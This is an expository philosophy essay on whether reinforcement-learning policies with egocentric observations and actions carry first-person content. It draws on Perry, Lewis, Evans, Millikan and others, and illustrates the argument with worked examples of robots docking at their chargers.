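# Implicit self-reference in reinforcement-learning agents: egocentric observations, actions and de se goals

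## What are a policy, an egocentric observation and a first-person thought?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent receives observations, chooses actions and receives numerical rewards. Training adjusts the program to increase its total reward. Many of these agents control a real or simulated body and sense the world from that body's location. When the distance sensor on the front of a robot reads "2 metres", the reading gives the distance from this robot to whatever is in front of it, although nothing in the number 2 stands for the robot. Some philosophers take this implicit self-reference to be a primitive relative of the thoughts that people express with the word "I", while others think the comparison is flawed.

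### The loop and the policy

The usual mathematical model of such an agent's situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) define it by eight items: a set of states S the world can be in, a set of actions A, a set of observations, a rule T for how states follow one another, a rule for which observations each state produces, a reward function R, a distribution over starting states, and a horizon H, the number of steps in a run.

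At each step, the world is in some state sₜ. The agent receives an observation oₜ, whose probability depends on that state, and takes an action aₜ. It receives the reward R(sₜ, aₜ), and the world moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with the probabilities that T assigns given sₜ and aₜ.

"Partially observable" means that the observation may not be enough to identify the state. For example, a robot with its camera against a blank wall gets much the same image in a dozen different corridors. The agent can read the state directly from the observation only when every state has its own distinct observation, in which case the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process.

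So what the agent has to go on is its history, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). A policy, π, is the rule that turns histories into actions: π(a | hₜ) is the probability that the agent takes action a after the history hₜ. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average over a run,

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁) ],

and training is a search for a policy with a high value. Some policies use only the latest observation, π(a | oₜ). *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as the naïve option and contrasts it with policies that use the whole run so far to estimate the hidden state. The robot at the blank wall could work out which corridor it is in if its policy made use of the two left turns it has just taken.

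The policy π takes neither the state nor the reward as input. The reward shapes the policy during training but does not appear in the history. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) concludes that, because the policy depends on observations alone, it may achieve a goal about the real state of the world "without realizing it".

A policy also doesn't specify who the agent is. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from histories that end in an observation to distributions over actions, and notes that the definition is symmetrical: swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Such a function has no body or location. The same trained network can run in two robots at once as two instances (running copies with their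 own inputs and outputs), and it is one policy in both. If an output concerns one robot and not the other, that is because the instance that produced it is connected to that robot's sensors and motors.

### Two ways to say where the charger is

A robot is in a room five squares wide and five deep. The square (x, y) is x-th from the west wall and y-th from the south wall. The robot stands at (2, 1), facing north, and its charger is at (4, 4).

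An allocentric observation gives positions in a frame fixed to the world, as a map does. For example, it might be "robot at (2, 1), facing north; charger at (4, 4)". An egocentric observation gives positions relative to the agent's own body or viewpoint. In the same situation, it might be "charger three squares ahead and two to the right".

Getting from the first kind to the second takes a subtraction and a rotation. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, convert game scenes this way before an agent sees them. They pick an anchor, usually the figure that the agent controls, and replace each object's position p by

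R(−φ) · (p − q),

where q is the anchor's position, φ is the angle through which the anchor has turned from a reference direction, and R(−φ) turns the result back by that angle. For the robot, p − q is (4, 4) − (2, 1) = (2, 3), or two squares east and three north. If north is the reference direction then φ is zero, the rotation changes nothing, and (2, 3) already means two to the right and three ahead.

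If the robot is instead at (1, 5), facing east, with the charger at (4, 3), the subtraction gives (3, −2), or three squares east and two south. Ahead is now east and right is south, so the rotation gives (2, 3) again. The egocentric observation is the same as before, although every entry on the map has changed.

The robot's own entry is always (0, 0), because it is the robot's position minus itself. A designer can therefore drop the entry without losing information, as Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019) did in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their grid world, the network with allocentric vision received a map of the agent's own square and its compass heading, while the network with egocentric vision received neither. Other designers keep the agent's figure in the picture but fix its position. In *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020), the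 figure stays at square (5, 5) wherever the agent moves, and the rest of the grid shifts around it.

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) describe an egocentric view as one that keeps the player's figure fixed and an allocentric view as one that keeps the world fixed. They gave their trained agents the egocentric view of a coin-collecting game, but gave human players the allocentric view because people in pilot tests found the shifting egocentric view confusing.

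Being egocentric and being partial are separate properties, though real sensors usually have both. An egocentric picture can show the entire room if it is big enough (Labash and colleagues needed an 11 × 21 input for an 11 × 11 room), and a map can have blank areas. An egocentric code merges some situations that a map distinguishes, like the two above, but it can also split what a map treats as one situation, so it isn't simply coarser. *Space is a latent sequence* (2022) describes a sequence-learning model that explored the same 7 × 7 room under both schemes. The allocentric version produced 9 distinct observations and the egocentric version 117. The model ended up with one node for each place in the allocentric version and four in the egocentric version, one for each direction the agent could face.

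Actions can also be egocentric, like "turn left" and "go forward", or allocentric, like "go north". Labash and colleagues varied observations and actions separately, so an agent might have egocentric vision but still have to choose between north, south, east and west. In both rooms above, "go forward" brings the robot one square closer to the charger, but the equivalent compass move is "go north" in the first room and "go east" in the second. Derstroff and colleagues point out that if the anchor has a heading and the actions use the world's frame, the policy's output has to be rotated back into that frame. When observations and actions are both egocentric, no step between the sensor and the motor requires the robot's own position or heading.

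### The shopper and the gods

Philosophers have approached the first person by asking what people believe when they believe something about themselves. The best-known example is in John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor, pushing his cart around a tall counter, hoping to tell the shopper with the torn sack about the mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart, and he stopped to straighten it.

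Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. At that moment he came to believe something new, which he would express as "I am making a mess". "I" is an indexical, an expression whose reference depends on who uses it, or where, or when. Perry's point is that the belief would not explain the same things if he picked himself out in any other way.

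"Perry came to believe that John Perry is making a mess" seems to explain why he stopped, but only because we assume he also believed "I am John Perry". Had he believed he was Charles de Gaulle, "de Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained it equally well. Thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi has the same problem, because he still has to believe that he is that philosopher. If he shaved this morning and forgot, the description is also false of him, but "I am making a mess" is still true.

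Perry treats "now" and "here" the same way. For example, a professor knows all day that the department meeting starts at noon, but sits still at noon and gets up only after coming to believe that it starts *now*. Philosophers dispute whether such cases make indexicals essential to thought and action, and Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, denies that he ever claimed they do.

Suppose that robots have beliefs, and that robot A, which has the emptiest battery in the building, is blocking a doorway.

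- *De dicto*: robot A believes that the robot with the emptiest battery, whichever one that is, is blocking the doorway.
- *De re*: robot A, watching a security feed, believes of the robot on the screen, which is in fact robot A, that it is blocking the doorway.
- *De se*: robot A believes that it itself is blocking the doorway.

Only the last belief gives robot A a reason to move out of the way. With either of the others, it might look for the culprit instead. Perry also gives a *de re* case, with mirrors at the ends of the counter. He sees a man with a leaking sack, does not recognise himself, and correctly believes of that man that he is making a mess. The belief is about Perry, but it leads him to push his cart faster.

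David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gave a more extreme case. He treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way for everything to be. To believe a proposition is to hold that one's own world is in the set. Lewis imagines two gods who share a world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each god knows exactly which world he is in, and so knows every proposition that is true in it. But neither knows which god he is, so what he lacks is not knowledge of a proposition.

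An opponent can deny that the gods know which world is theirs. Perhaps a second world matches the first in every quality but has the two gods in each other's places, and the god on the tallest mountain does not know that he lives in the first. Lewis replies that even if this god were certain he was in the first world, he still would not know which of its two mountains he was on. He would even know that the proposition he would express by saying "I am on the tallest mountain" is true, but he could not tell that his words would express that proposition.

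The reply seems right, because it grants everything the opponent asked for and the ignorance remains. But the argument depends heavily on the intuition that such gods are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) reasonably observes that arguments from ignorance nearly always need science fiction, since ordinary people have some description that they believe fits only them. Arguments from differences in behaviour don't need it. The entry retells another of Perry's cases, in which a bear attacks one of two hikers while the other watches. Both agree about who is being attacked and who is watching, but the one under attack curls up into a ball and the other runs for help. They have the same picture of the world, so something else has to explain why they act differently.

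### Worlds with a centre

Lewis's solution is to make the units of belief smaller than whole worlds. He took the idea from W. V. Quine, who had considered a cat that wants to get onto a roof to escape a dog. If the content of the cat's desire is a set of worlds, it is unclear whether the set should include a world with two such cats, one safe on a roof and one in a dog's jaws. Lewis marks an inhabitant of each world, where Quine had suggested marking a point, a proposal Quine did not adopt in the end.

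A centred world is a pair (w, c), where w is a possible world and the centre c is an individual in w at a particular time. (The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the time separately and speaks of triples, which comes to the same thing.) Any ordinary proposition P, being a set of worlds, has a counterpart among sets of pairs:

P* = {(w, c) : w is in P}.

Let w be the gods' world, with c₁ the god on the tallest mountain and c₂ the god on the coldest. Whether a pair belongs to P* depends on w alone. So P* contains both (w, c₁) and (w, c₂), or it contains neither, and this holds for every proposition P whatsoever. Now take

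T = {(w, c) : c lives on the tallest mountain in w}.

T contains (w, c₁) but not (w, c₂). A proposition is a set of worlds, so its counterpart contains either both pairs or neither. T is therefore not the counterpart of any proposition, and it is what the god on the tallest mountain has yet to learn.

Lewis prefers an equivalent formulation in terms of properties, in which to believe T is to ascribe to oneself the property of living on the tallest mountain. Perry instead keeps ordinary objects of belief and distinguishes them from the state a believer is in. All shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same state, which leads each of them to check a cart, but they believe different things because each belief is about the shopper who holds it. Lewis thought Perry's approach would work as well as his own but was more complicated.

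Neither of them was writing about trained policies, but their ideas are easy to extend to this case. Suppose robot A is at (2, 1) and robot B is at (4, 3), both facing north, and the charger is at (4, 4). "The charger is at (4, 4)" is true of this world whichever robot is the centre, but "The charger is one square ahead" is true only if the centre is B. Egocentric observations can therefore distinguish centred worlds that differ only in their centre, which a complete map can't do. A robot that had only such a map would be in the same position as the gods, because it wouldn't know which robot it was. Perry's scheme also fits, since two instances of one policy can be in the same internal state and therefore act in the same way, while the success of each action depends on facts about a different robot.

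A theorist can assign a set of centred worlds to a distance sensor's reading, but this does not show that the sensor, or the policy that uses it, has anything like the belief Perry acquired in the supermarket. The god who learns T presumably has some way of thinking of himself, whereas the policy in the five-by-five room may have no self-representation, meaning no internal state or component that stands for the robot. Perry argued in 1986 that simple information about oneself needs no such component. The first of two questions is whether his argument carries over to policies, so that a policy could have first-person content without a self-representation.

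The second concerns goals. Lewis extends his account from belief to desire, which matters wherever agents share a world. If one agent wants to lead and another wants to follow, they want different things, even though they favour exactly the same worlds, those in which the first leads and the second follows. Lewis's example is an amnesiac lost in a library who has narrowed his position down to two buildings. The way out is down in one building and up in the other, and he knows that each building has an amnesiac in it. If both men go down, one gets out and the other does not, in the same world. The goal "that I get out" is therefore a *de se* goal, a goal about oneself as oneself, and cannot be a preference for some worlds over others.

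A robot that reliably drives to its charger might have the *de se* goal "that I reach the charger". It might instead have the *de re* goal that robot A reaches the charger, whether or not it is robot A, or the agent-neutral goal that someone reaches the charger. When there is only one robot in the room, all three goals produce the same behaviour. The second question is whether implicit reference to its own agent is enough for a policy to have the *de se* goal.

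## How can a policy concern its own agent without representing it?

In *Thought without Representation* (1986), Perry argues that a person can have information about himself without representing himself. In his opening example, he sees a cup of coffee in front of him, reaches out and drinks from it. He must have learned how far the cup was from him and in which direction, because how he needs to move his arm depends on that and not on where in the building the cup is. Yet he isn't in his own field of vision, so his experience includes a perception of the cup but none of himself. It is therefore puzzling that he can learn from it about a relation between the two.

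One answer is that a person's belief represents him even though his perception doesn't. He sees a cup, comes to believe that it is two feet from *him*, and moves accordingly. Perry thinks a simple reach doesn't require such a belief, and he argues for this with an example about the weather.

### Rain in Palo Alto and rain in Z-land

Perry plans to play tennis one Saturday morning in Palo Alto. His son looks out of the window and says "It is raining", and Perry goes back to sleep. The remark is true because it is raining in Palo Alto. Other places are dry at that moment, so rain is a relation between a time and a place. The present tense supplies the time, but no word supplies the place, since "it" is only there for the grammar. Perry calls Palo Alto an *unarticulated constituent* of the remark because it belongs to what the son said, although no part of his sentence stands for it.

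The son could still have had Palo Alto in mind. If he had just been on the phone to his brother in Murdock, and Perry had asked how things were there, the same sentence would have been about Murdock. So the place may be in the thought even though it is not in the words. Perry invents the Z-landers to remove it from the thought as well.

A small, isolated group lives in a place we can call Z-land. They never travel, never hear from anyone elsewhere, and have no name for where they live. When one of them sees rain and says "It is raining", the others close their windows, call off their picnics and pick up umbrellas, and they have no other use for the sentence.

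What the Z-landers say is true if it is raining in Z-land. But it would be odd to credit them with an idea of Z-land, since an idea of a place serves to tell it apart from other places. They never need to do that, because the place where they see rain is always the place where it will wet them. Perry describes their belief as *concerning* Z-land without being *about* it. A belief is about the things its parts stand for, and it concerns anything else its truth depends on.

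Let R(t, p) mean that it rains at time t in place p. The son's remark has the complete content R(t, Palo Alto). A Z-lander's belief has the content R(t, · ), with a gap for the place that the Z-lander's circumstances fill. The Z-landers need only a one-argument notion of rain because the place never varies for them.

In *Adverbial Account of Intransitive Self-Consciousness*, de Sá Pereira (2015) treats Z-land as part of the circumstance in which we evaluate the belief, not of its content. He treats experience the same way, with "selfless" content that we evaluate at a world centred on the person having the experience. He presents this as a correction to Perry, but it seems close to what Perry means by "concerns". He also discusses Perry's more familiar example of time zones. Before people in distant places compared clocks, they gave the time for their local zone without having any concept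 of a zone.

In Perry's coffee example, "two feet ahead" is a relation between a cup and a perceiver, but the belief concerns the perceiver without representing them, just as the weather reports concern Z-land without representing it. The belief has to register the cup's distance and direction. It doesn't have to identify the person who sees the cup with the person who reaches for it, because the eyes and the arm belong to the same body. That fact coordinates seeing with reaching, though it isn't part of the belief.

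In *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, Musholt (2015) distinguishes having a perspective from representing it. She argues that representing itself would be an unnecessary burden on an organism that can deal with its surroundings without doing so.

Mitchell's *Self-Locating Content in Visual Experience and the ‘Here-Replacement’ Account* gives an everyday example of this. Someone moving house tries to lift a piece of furniture, finds it heavy and drops it. His brother then lifts it easily, which shows that heaviness in this sense is a relation between a thing and a lifter. But the first man could drop the furniture without feeling it as heavy *for him*.

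Mitchell thinks the strategy fails for a golf ball flying at one's head, because an approaching ball must be approaching something. If we leave out the destination, "ball approaching" fits a ball on its way to the green just as well. He therefore adds an element that works like "here", which still avoids "me". This may be right about conscious visual experience, which is all he means to discuss. A sensor doesn't have the problem, because it measures distance from itself. If the robot is stationary, a distance that keeps falling while the direction stays the same means that the ball is coming straight at the sensor, and a ball on its way to the green produces different readings.

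### One policy in two robots

Perry doesn't discuss trained policies, so what follows is an extension of his argument and not something he claimed. Let o(w, c) be what the agent at centre c observes in world w, and take a simple policy π that uses only the latest observation and always gives the same output for the same input. Let f(w, c, a) be the world that results when the body at c carries out action a. One step of the loop is then

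a = π(o(w, c)),  w′ = f(w, c, a).

The centre c is an input to o, because what a camera delivers depends on which robot carries it and where that robot is. It is also an input to f, because the output moves that particular robot's wheels. The policy network π receives an observation that depends on c, but it doesn't receive c itself.

The policy's success condition is the set

S(π) = {(w, c) : running π from c in w succeeds}.

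Someone has to decide what counts as success for a policy π, such as docking at a charger within a minute. S is then the set of pairs, each made up of a world and an agent at a time in that world, from which π succeeds. If chance plays a part, S can contain the pairs from which π succeeds with at least some chosen probability. These pairs are centred worlds, so S is the same kind of set that Lewis uses for the contents of belief and desire. It is equivalent to the property of being in a situation from which π succeeds.

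Suppose robots A and B run the same policy with identical weights. Each has its own charger in view and receives two numbers: the distance d to that charger in metres, and its bearing θ in degrees, positive to the right and negative to the left. Ten times a second, the policy sets the wheel speeds, in metres per second, to

left wheel = d/10 + θ/100,  right wheel = d/10 − θ/100.

A designer could write this rule by hand, and a trained network could compute the same function.

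| Robot | Distance | Bearing | Left wheel | Right wheel | First movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 m | 20° right | 0.5 | 0.1 | curves right |
| B | 1 m | 10° left | 0.0 | 0.2 | turns left |

As each robot turns towards its charger, the bearing shrinks, the wheel speeds even out and the robot drives straight, slowing as it gets closer. If docking means coming within 5 centimetres, A docks after about 41 seconds and B after about 30, at different chargers. The weights don't assign either robot to a particular charger. If A and B had swapped starting points, facing the same ways, each would have docked at the other's charger.

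Now add robot C, in the same world. Its charger is also 3 metres away and 20° to the right, but behind a pane of clean glass. C starts with the same observation as A, so the policy gives the same output, and C drives into the glass. S(π) contains the pair (w, A) but not (w, C). A set of worlds couldn't distinguish A from C, just as it couldn't distinguish Lewis's two gods. The inputs and outputs were the same until C hit the glass, so A's movements were right and C's wrong because of a fact about each robot's own surroundings that neither network registered.

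In *On Knowing Who I Am*, Perry calls this pattern efficiency, a term from his earlier work with Jon Barwise. He describes two soldiers, Elwood and Ellen, sitting at a bar, each with a mug of beer in front of them. Their perceptual states and arm movements are more or less the same, but each drinks from their own mug. Similarly, two chickens each see a kernel of corn, walk forward and peck. The same perceptual states and movements serve a whole species because each animal's position determines what the states carry information about and what the movements achieve.

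Engineers rely on this too. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained one network of 650,000 parameters to control every car, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulated traffic scene, up to 32 at a time. Each road user has its own destination and observes its neighbours and the nearby road in its own frame. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road. In one test, on scenes not used in training, the network controlled a single car while all the other road users followed recorded human trajectories. The version trained without human driving data brought its car to the destination in time and without mishap for about 97 per cent of the pairs (w, c) in that test, which means those pairs were in S(π).

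The observation also includes the road user's own state, in the same position in the input for all 32 road users. This part of the input gives a particular car's state only because that car's instance of the policy receives it, so it isn't a self-representation, though it might look like one.

In Perry's terms, the output of A's instance concerns A but isn't about A, because no part of the network or its input stands for A. This doesn't settle whether the output is about anything, even the charger, since a thermostat's reading also concerns only one room.

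### Crossed wires

The centre c appears twice in each step of the loop, once for the sensors and once for the motors, and Perry's premise is that it is the same c both times. Suppose an engineer connects A's camera, through the policy, to B's wheels and leaves A's wheels unconnected. The step becomes

a = π(o(w, A)),  w′ = f(w, B, a).

A stands still, so its camera keeps giving 3 metres and 20° to the right, and the policy keeps setting the wheels to 0.5 and 0.1. If B's wheels are 40 centimetres apart, B drives clockwise in a circle with a radius of 30 centimetres, completing a lap every 6.3 seconds and never getting within 79 centimetres of its charger.

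The numbers are correct for A, but they control the wheels of B, whose charger is 1 metre away on the left. The feedback is also lost. Normally, turning reduces the bearing, and the robot stops turning once the bearing is small enough. Here, A's camera keeps sending the same picture however much B turns.

If the engineer also connects B's camera to A's wheels, there is feedback again, but it increases both robots' errors. A receives B's command and turns left, away from the charger on its right, while B receives A's command and turns right, away from the charger on its left. A tenth of a second later, the bearings have grown to about 23° and 16°, so the next corrections are larger and still go to the wrong robots.

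This double crossing does no harm only if both robots start at exactly the same distance and bearing. Each camera's readings are then also correct for the other robot, and both robots dock. But crossed corrections magnify any difference in bearing, so the slightest bump would prevent docking. The policy therefore needs readings that match the situation of whichever body its output moves. Having the sensors and motors on the same body guarantees this match, which would otherwise depend on luck.

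In all these cases the network computes the same function with the same weights, and each reading is accurate for the place it comes from. So a success condition can't belong to a network on its own. With the wires crossed, we need one index, s, for the robot with the sensors and another, m, for the robot with the motors, and the full success condition is a set of triples (w, s, m). S(π) is the subset in which s = m. Writing S(π) as a set of pairs assumes Perry's premise.

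People can imagine the same thing happening to themselves. In Perry's version, a mad scientist at the cinema connects the nerves from one person's stomach to another's brain, so that the more the first person eats, the fuller the second feels. Perry therefore calls hunger a "normally self-informative" way of knowing. In the comments on Musholt's post, a reader asks how the first person can be secure in experience if the connection is contingent. Musholt answers that there may be possible worlds where it fails, but this shouldn't matter for beings in a world where it always holds.

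That seems a good answer for animals, but it is weaker for robots, because people move their cameras. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) studied robot arms that learn by imitating demonstrations, with cameras separate from the arm. They built two versions of six simulated tasks, one with the robot always in the same position relative to the table and floor, and one with that position varied. A standard type of policy did worse on all six tasks when the robot's position varied. The researchers concluded that such policies had been using the table and floor to infer where the camera was relative to the robot.

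They then gave the policies the camera's position and orientation as an extra input. Success rates rose for all three types of policy on all six tasks, though by very different amounts. For the standard type, the rate rose from 33.6 to 60.6 per cent for lifting an object, but only from 28.7 to 29.7 per cent for rolling a ball. These policies were trained by imitation, not reinforcement learning, but they depend in the same way on a fixed arrangement of camera and body.

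*Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which moving a robot's base by about 3 centimetres halved the success rate of a policy trained with the base in one place. The paper adds that if all the training data come from one camera position, an input that gives this position stays constant throughout training, so the network cannot learn how to respond when the input changes.

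That network is in the same position as the Z-landers. In de Sá Pereira's continuation of their story, anthropologists give them mobile phones. Once they report the weather to people elsewhere, the place can vary, so they have to refer to Z-land and need a concept of it to do so. The extra input in the robot experiments similarly represents the relation between camera and arm, which now varies. It doesn't identify the robot, because each policy still controls just one arm.

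An agent with beliefs could instead cope with rearranged sensors by interpreting each signal relative to the organ that sent it. *Integrating centred information* (Schwarz 2026) imagines eyes removed from a head and put elsewhere, with radio links in place of nerves. If an eye transmits "red wall ahead", the owner should conclude that there is a red wall ahead of *my eye*, rather than simply that there is a red wall ahead. With several displaced organs, each signal would need a tag for the organ it came from. Even an ordinary body poses this problem on a small scale, since a pencil held 5 centimetres from the eyes isn't 5 centimetres from the hand. Perry's integrated body therefore still needs coordination, but it keeps the offsets steady enough for evolution, learning or training to build them into the response.

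### Blackburn's objection

Blackburn's reply in the symposium concerns what it takes to understand that one sees a tree. He draws on Gareth Evans, who argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that this requires conceiving of oneself as a thing that has a location and lasts through time.

On Evans's view, someone who is aware of a tree can judge "I see a tree" without looking for a perceiver. But the judgement ascribes a property, seeing a tree, to somebody. To understand it, one has to grasp that other people could have the same property, and what sort of thing has it. Location matters because a tree can drop out of view when something happens to it or when the viewer moves. A person who couldn't distinguish these cases wouldn't have the idea of a tree that is still there when nobody is looking, and distinguishing them means thinking of oneself as having a position and remaining the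 same person when it changes.

Much of Evans's account of "I" fits Perry's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evans on First-Person Thought*, Evans ties "I"-thoughts to special inputs and outputs. A headache disposes me to think "I have a headache" without my first identifying whose head it is, and "I"-beliefs prompt action, as Perry's did in the supermarket. But Evans also requires the thinker to grasp that he is one object among many in an objective world. Blackburn needs this second requirement, which is controversial.

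Evans describes a crossed-wires case in which someone's introspective information comes from one person and their bodily experience from another. Their idea of "I" would refer to nobody, though they would have the illusion of thinking about themselves. The rewired robots have no idea of "I" that could lose its reference, so their only failure is not reaching their chargers.

If Evans is right, a perception that merely concerns Perry's coffee drinker isn't enough for him to *understand* that the cup is in front of him. This counts against calling such a state self-knowledge, at least in any sense that implies understanding. Perry, however, uses the phrase "primitive self-knowledge" in his 2023 paper and applies it to snails too. A snail presumably has no conception of itself as a lasting object in an objective world, so on Evans's view it doesn't know that *it* has food in front of it.

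Perry said that because the eyes and the arm belong to one body, a perception can guide a reach without any part of it standing for the person reaching. Evans's requirement doesn't conflict with this claim, because it applies to judging that one sees a tree, and docking doesn't involve a judgement of that kind. Evans arguably agrees with Perry about perception itself, since Mitchell lists both of them, along with Musholt, among the philosophers who exclude the perceiver from the content of visual experience. Perry can also accept that some thoughts require more, because he distinguishes several levels of belief, from primary to identificatory.

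The objection does identify something the docking policy lacks: a general notion of being 3 metres from a charger that it could apply to different robots. Robot A's input can carry the information that a charger is 3 metres from A, but not that one is 3 metres from B, because the policy has no variable for which robot the distance is measured from. It therefore couldn't compare the two distances to let the closer robot go first. That would be a serious limitation in an agent that had to share a single charger, but it doesn't stop A from reaching its own.

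Musholt's view accommodates both points. She holds that perception carries self-concerning information without a component that refers to the self, and that a thinker who has a concept of self can then make the information explicit in a judgement. A policy of this kind would have only the implicit information. Its success condition mentions a centre, but that centre is part of the theorist's description and specifies where and when to check whether the policy works. Guillot (2013), in *The Limits of Selflessness*, warns that philosophers who explain first-person thought by evaluating selfless contents at a centre use "centre" in both a thin and a rich sense. The thin sense is enough for the robots' docking, but Guillot argues that these philosophers' most ambitious aims require the rich sense, and that relying on it deprives the theory of much of its explanatory power.

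## Is this really first-person content?

We can speak of *implicit indexicality* when a state's truth or success depends on the agent that has it, as the docking policy's does, but no part of the state stands for that agent. But several philosophers deny that anything indexical happens in such cases, and some deny that the first person has any special connection with action.

Perry's phrase "essential indexical" causes part of the trouble. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry explains that he meant it to apply to words. In his example, Jane tells her office-mate Fred that a committee meeting starts at noon. Then she looks at her watch, says "It starts now" and dashes off. Her "now" is essential because it lets Fred work out why she left, which "noon" would not have done. Perry never claimed that Jane needs an inner counterpart of the word to leave.

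### Essential but not indexical

Ruth Millikan, in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, argues that people need a special way of thinking about themselves in order to act, but that it doesn't work like an indexical. To understand an indexical, one has to work out from the context what it refers to. Suppose a postcard arrives from Barcelona saying "I am leaving for a few days in Rome". The reader needs the signature, Alvin, to know who is leaving. Even then, knowing that Alvin wrote "I" doesn't help the reader do anything to Alvin, because it doesn't reveal where he is relative to the reader. To act on a thing, a person needs information such as how far away it is, or how heavy it is compared with her own strength, and interpreting an indexical doesn't supply that.

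Millikan calls her own way of thinking about herself "@RM". It stands for a person whom she knows how to move directly, without pushing or persuading. @RM is more like a name than an indexical, because it only occurs in her own head and always refers to her, so she never has to check the context to find its referent. A brain reader who found the same symbol in everybody's head would need to check whose head it was in, but the thinker doesn't. @RM differs from her other names for herself in its connection to her abilities.

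Millikan doubts that people use even this self-name very often. A honeybee's dance shows the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun. Bees can vary the direction, but they can't change the dance to give the direction relative to the moon, or to report danger instead of nectar. Seeing is similar, because a person can't see the church across the square from a place where she isn't standing. The docking policy is similar too, because its two inputs vary with the charger's distance and bearing, but no input could be changed to indicate which robot they are measured from. On Millikan's account, the policy has the useful connection between information and movement but no self-name.

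Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, agrees that indexicality is irrelevant, but claims to prove that action requires an egocentric mental state. He imagines a creature, C, that lives on a line and eats objects called Os by shooting out its tongue when one is a metre away. Any other creature that wanted to react at that moment would normally have to find out two things, where the O is and where C is. C needs only one piece of information, such as the time an echo takes to return. Also seeing its own reflection would not help C hunt. Prosser therefore calls C's representation of the distance *first-person redundant*.

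The docking policy saves even more, because it needs only the distance and bearing to the charger. Someone steering robot A with a map would need five numbers: two for A's position, one for its heading and two for the charger's position.

Prosser's proof is a regress. R(S, o) stands for a representation, available to anyone, that agent S stands in relation R to object o. R({S}, o) stands for a first-person redundant representation of the same fact. Suppose S wants to act on o and has only R₁(S, o).

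1. S is then in the same position as anyone else who wants S to act on o, and has to get S to move.
2. To get S to move, S must represent some relation R₂ between itself and S.
3. If that representation is R₂(S, S), it is again available to anyone, and S needs a third relation, R₃, to make use of it.
4. The series ends only when S has a representation of the form R({S}, …), which S can use without first working out who S is.

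He concludes that ordinary actions, and perhaps all actions, need such a state. The state isn't indexical, because no element of it changes reference from one person to another when two people are both in it, as they are when each has an object on their left. The words "left" and "near" are egocentric but not indexical.

The regress seems to show that at some point an agent must rely on something other than impersonal information. It is less clear that this must be a representation, because a wire might be enough. In the docking policy, the bearing is a plausible candidate for a representation, since it varies with the charger's direction and can be wrong. The connection from the network to the wheels isn't a plausible candidate, although without it the bearing would have no effect. Prosser also disagrees with Perry about whether the state's content includes the agent. Prosser thinks it does,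 even though the agent doesn't need to identify itself. It is hard to see how the answer could affect anything the robot does.

### What makes François duck?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), deny that action needs anything first-personal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* sets out their main example. François is about to be shot, and he ducks. The usual explanation would be that he thinks "I am about to be shot". Cappelen and Dever offer this one instead:

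- François believes that François is about to be shot.
- François desires that François not be shot.
- François believes that if François ducks, he will not be shot.

They challenge their opponents to say what is missing.

José Luis Bermúdez answers that François could have all three attitudes and still not duck, because he might believe that he isn't François. Daniel Morgan replied in 2019 that François might use "François" the way Millikan uses @RM, in which case Bermúdez would have to suppose that François believes he isn't himself. Another reply, suggested by Ofra Magidor's work, is that no list of attitudes guarantees an action, because paralysis can also stop a person from acting.

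An objection that compares two people is harder to answer. Anais is standing nearby and has the same three attitudes, but she runs for help. Cappelen and Dever say that *François ducks* is an action available to François and not to Anais. Dilip Ninan replies that ducking is available to both of them, so we still want to know why only François ducks. Stephan Torre adds that Anais might have a magical power to make François duck. She presumably wouldn't use it if she didn't know about it, so the availability of an action isn't enough to explain why someone performs it.

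What connects a belief about François to François's own muscles? Suppose an overhead camera sends the same map to robots A and B. Each robot runs a program that works out how A should drive, and both programs output "A: left wheel 0.5, right wheel 0.1". If each robot sends these numbers straight to its own motors, A curves towards its charger and B turns away from its charger. An engineer could prevent this by giving each robot a label and having it carry out only the commands addressed to that label, so that B would stay where it is.

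This supports part of what Cappelen and Dever say. A doesn't need an extra belief of the form "I am A", because a label in its motor controller is enough. But the map and the result are the same in both robots, so they don't explain why only A moves. Explaining that requires the label or the wiring, and the three attitudes in François's case leave out whatever has the same function in him. Cappelen and Dever could reasonably call this missing factor physiology, and their opponents could just as reasonably say it is what they meant by the first person.

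Molyneux and Teller, in *Modeling De Se Belief*, give a more detailed design for such a connection. Their imaginary agent keeps a file on each object it has encountered, with one part for beliefs about the object and another for objectives concerning it. When the agent comes to believe two files are about the same thing, it links them, and the information in each then counts as being in both. One file is headed "Designated Agent". The agent's practical reasoning ends in instructions such as "get X to do B". If X's file is linked to the Designated Agent file, the instruction goes down an internal channel and the agent's body carries it out. Otherwise the agent broadcasts it to everyone else.

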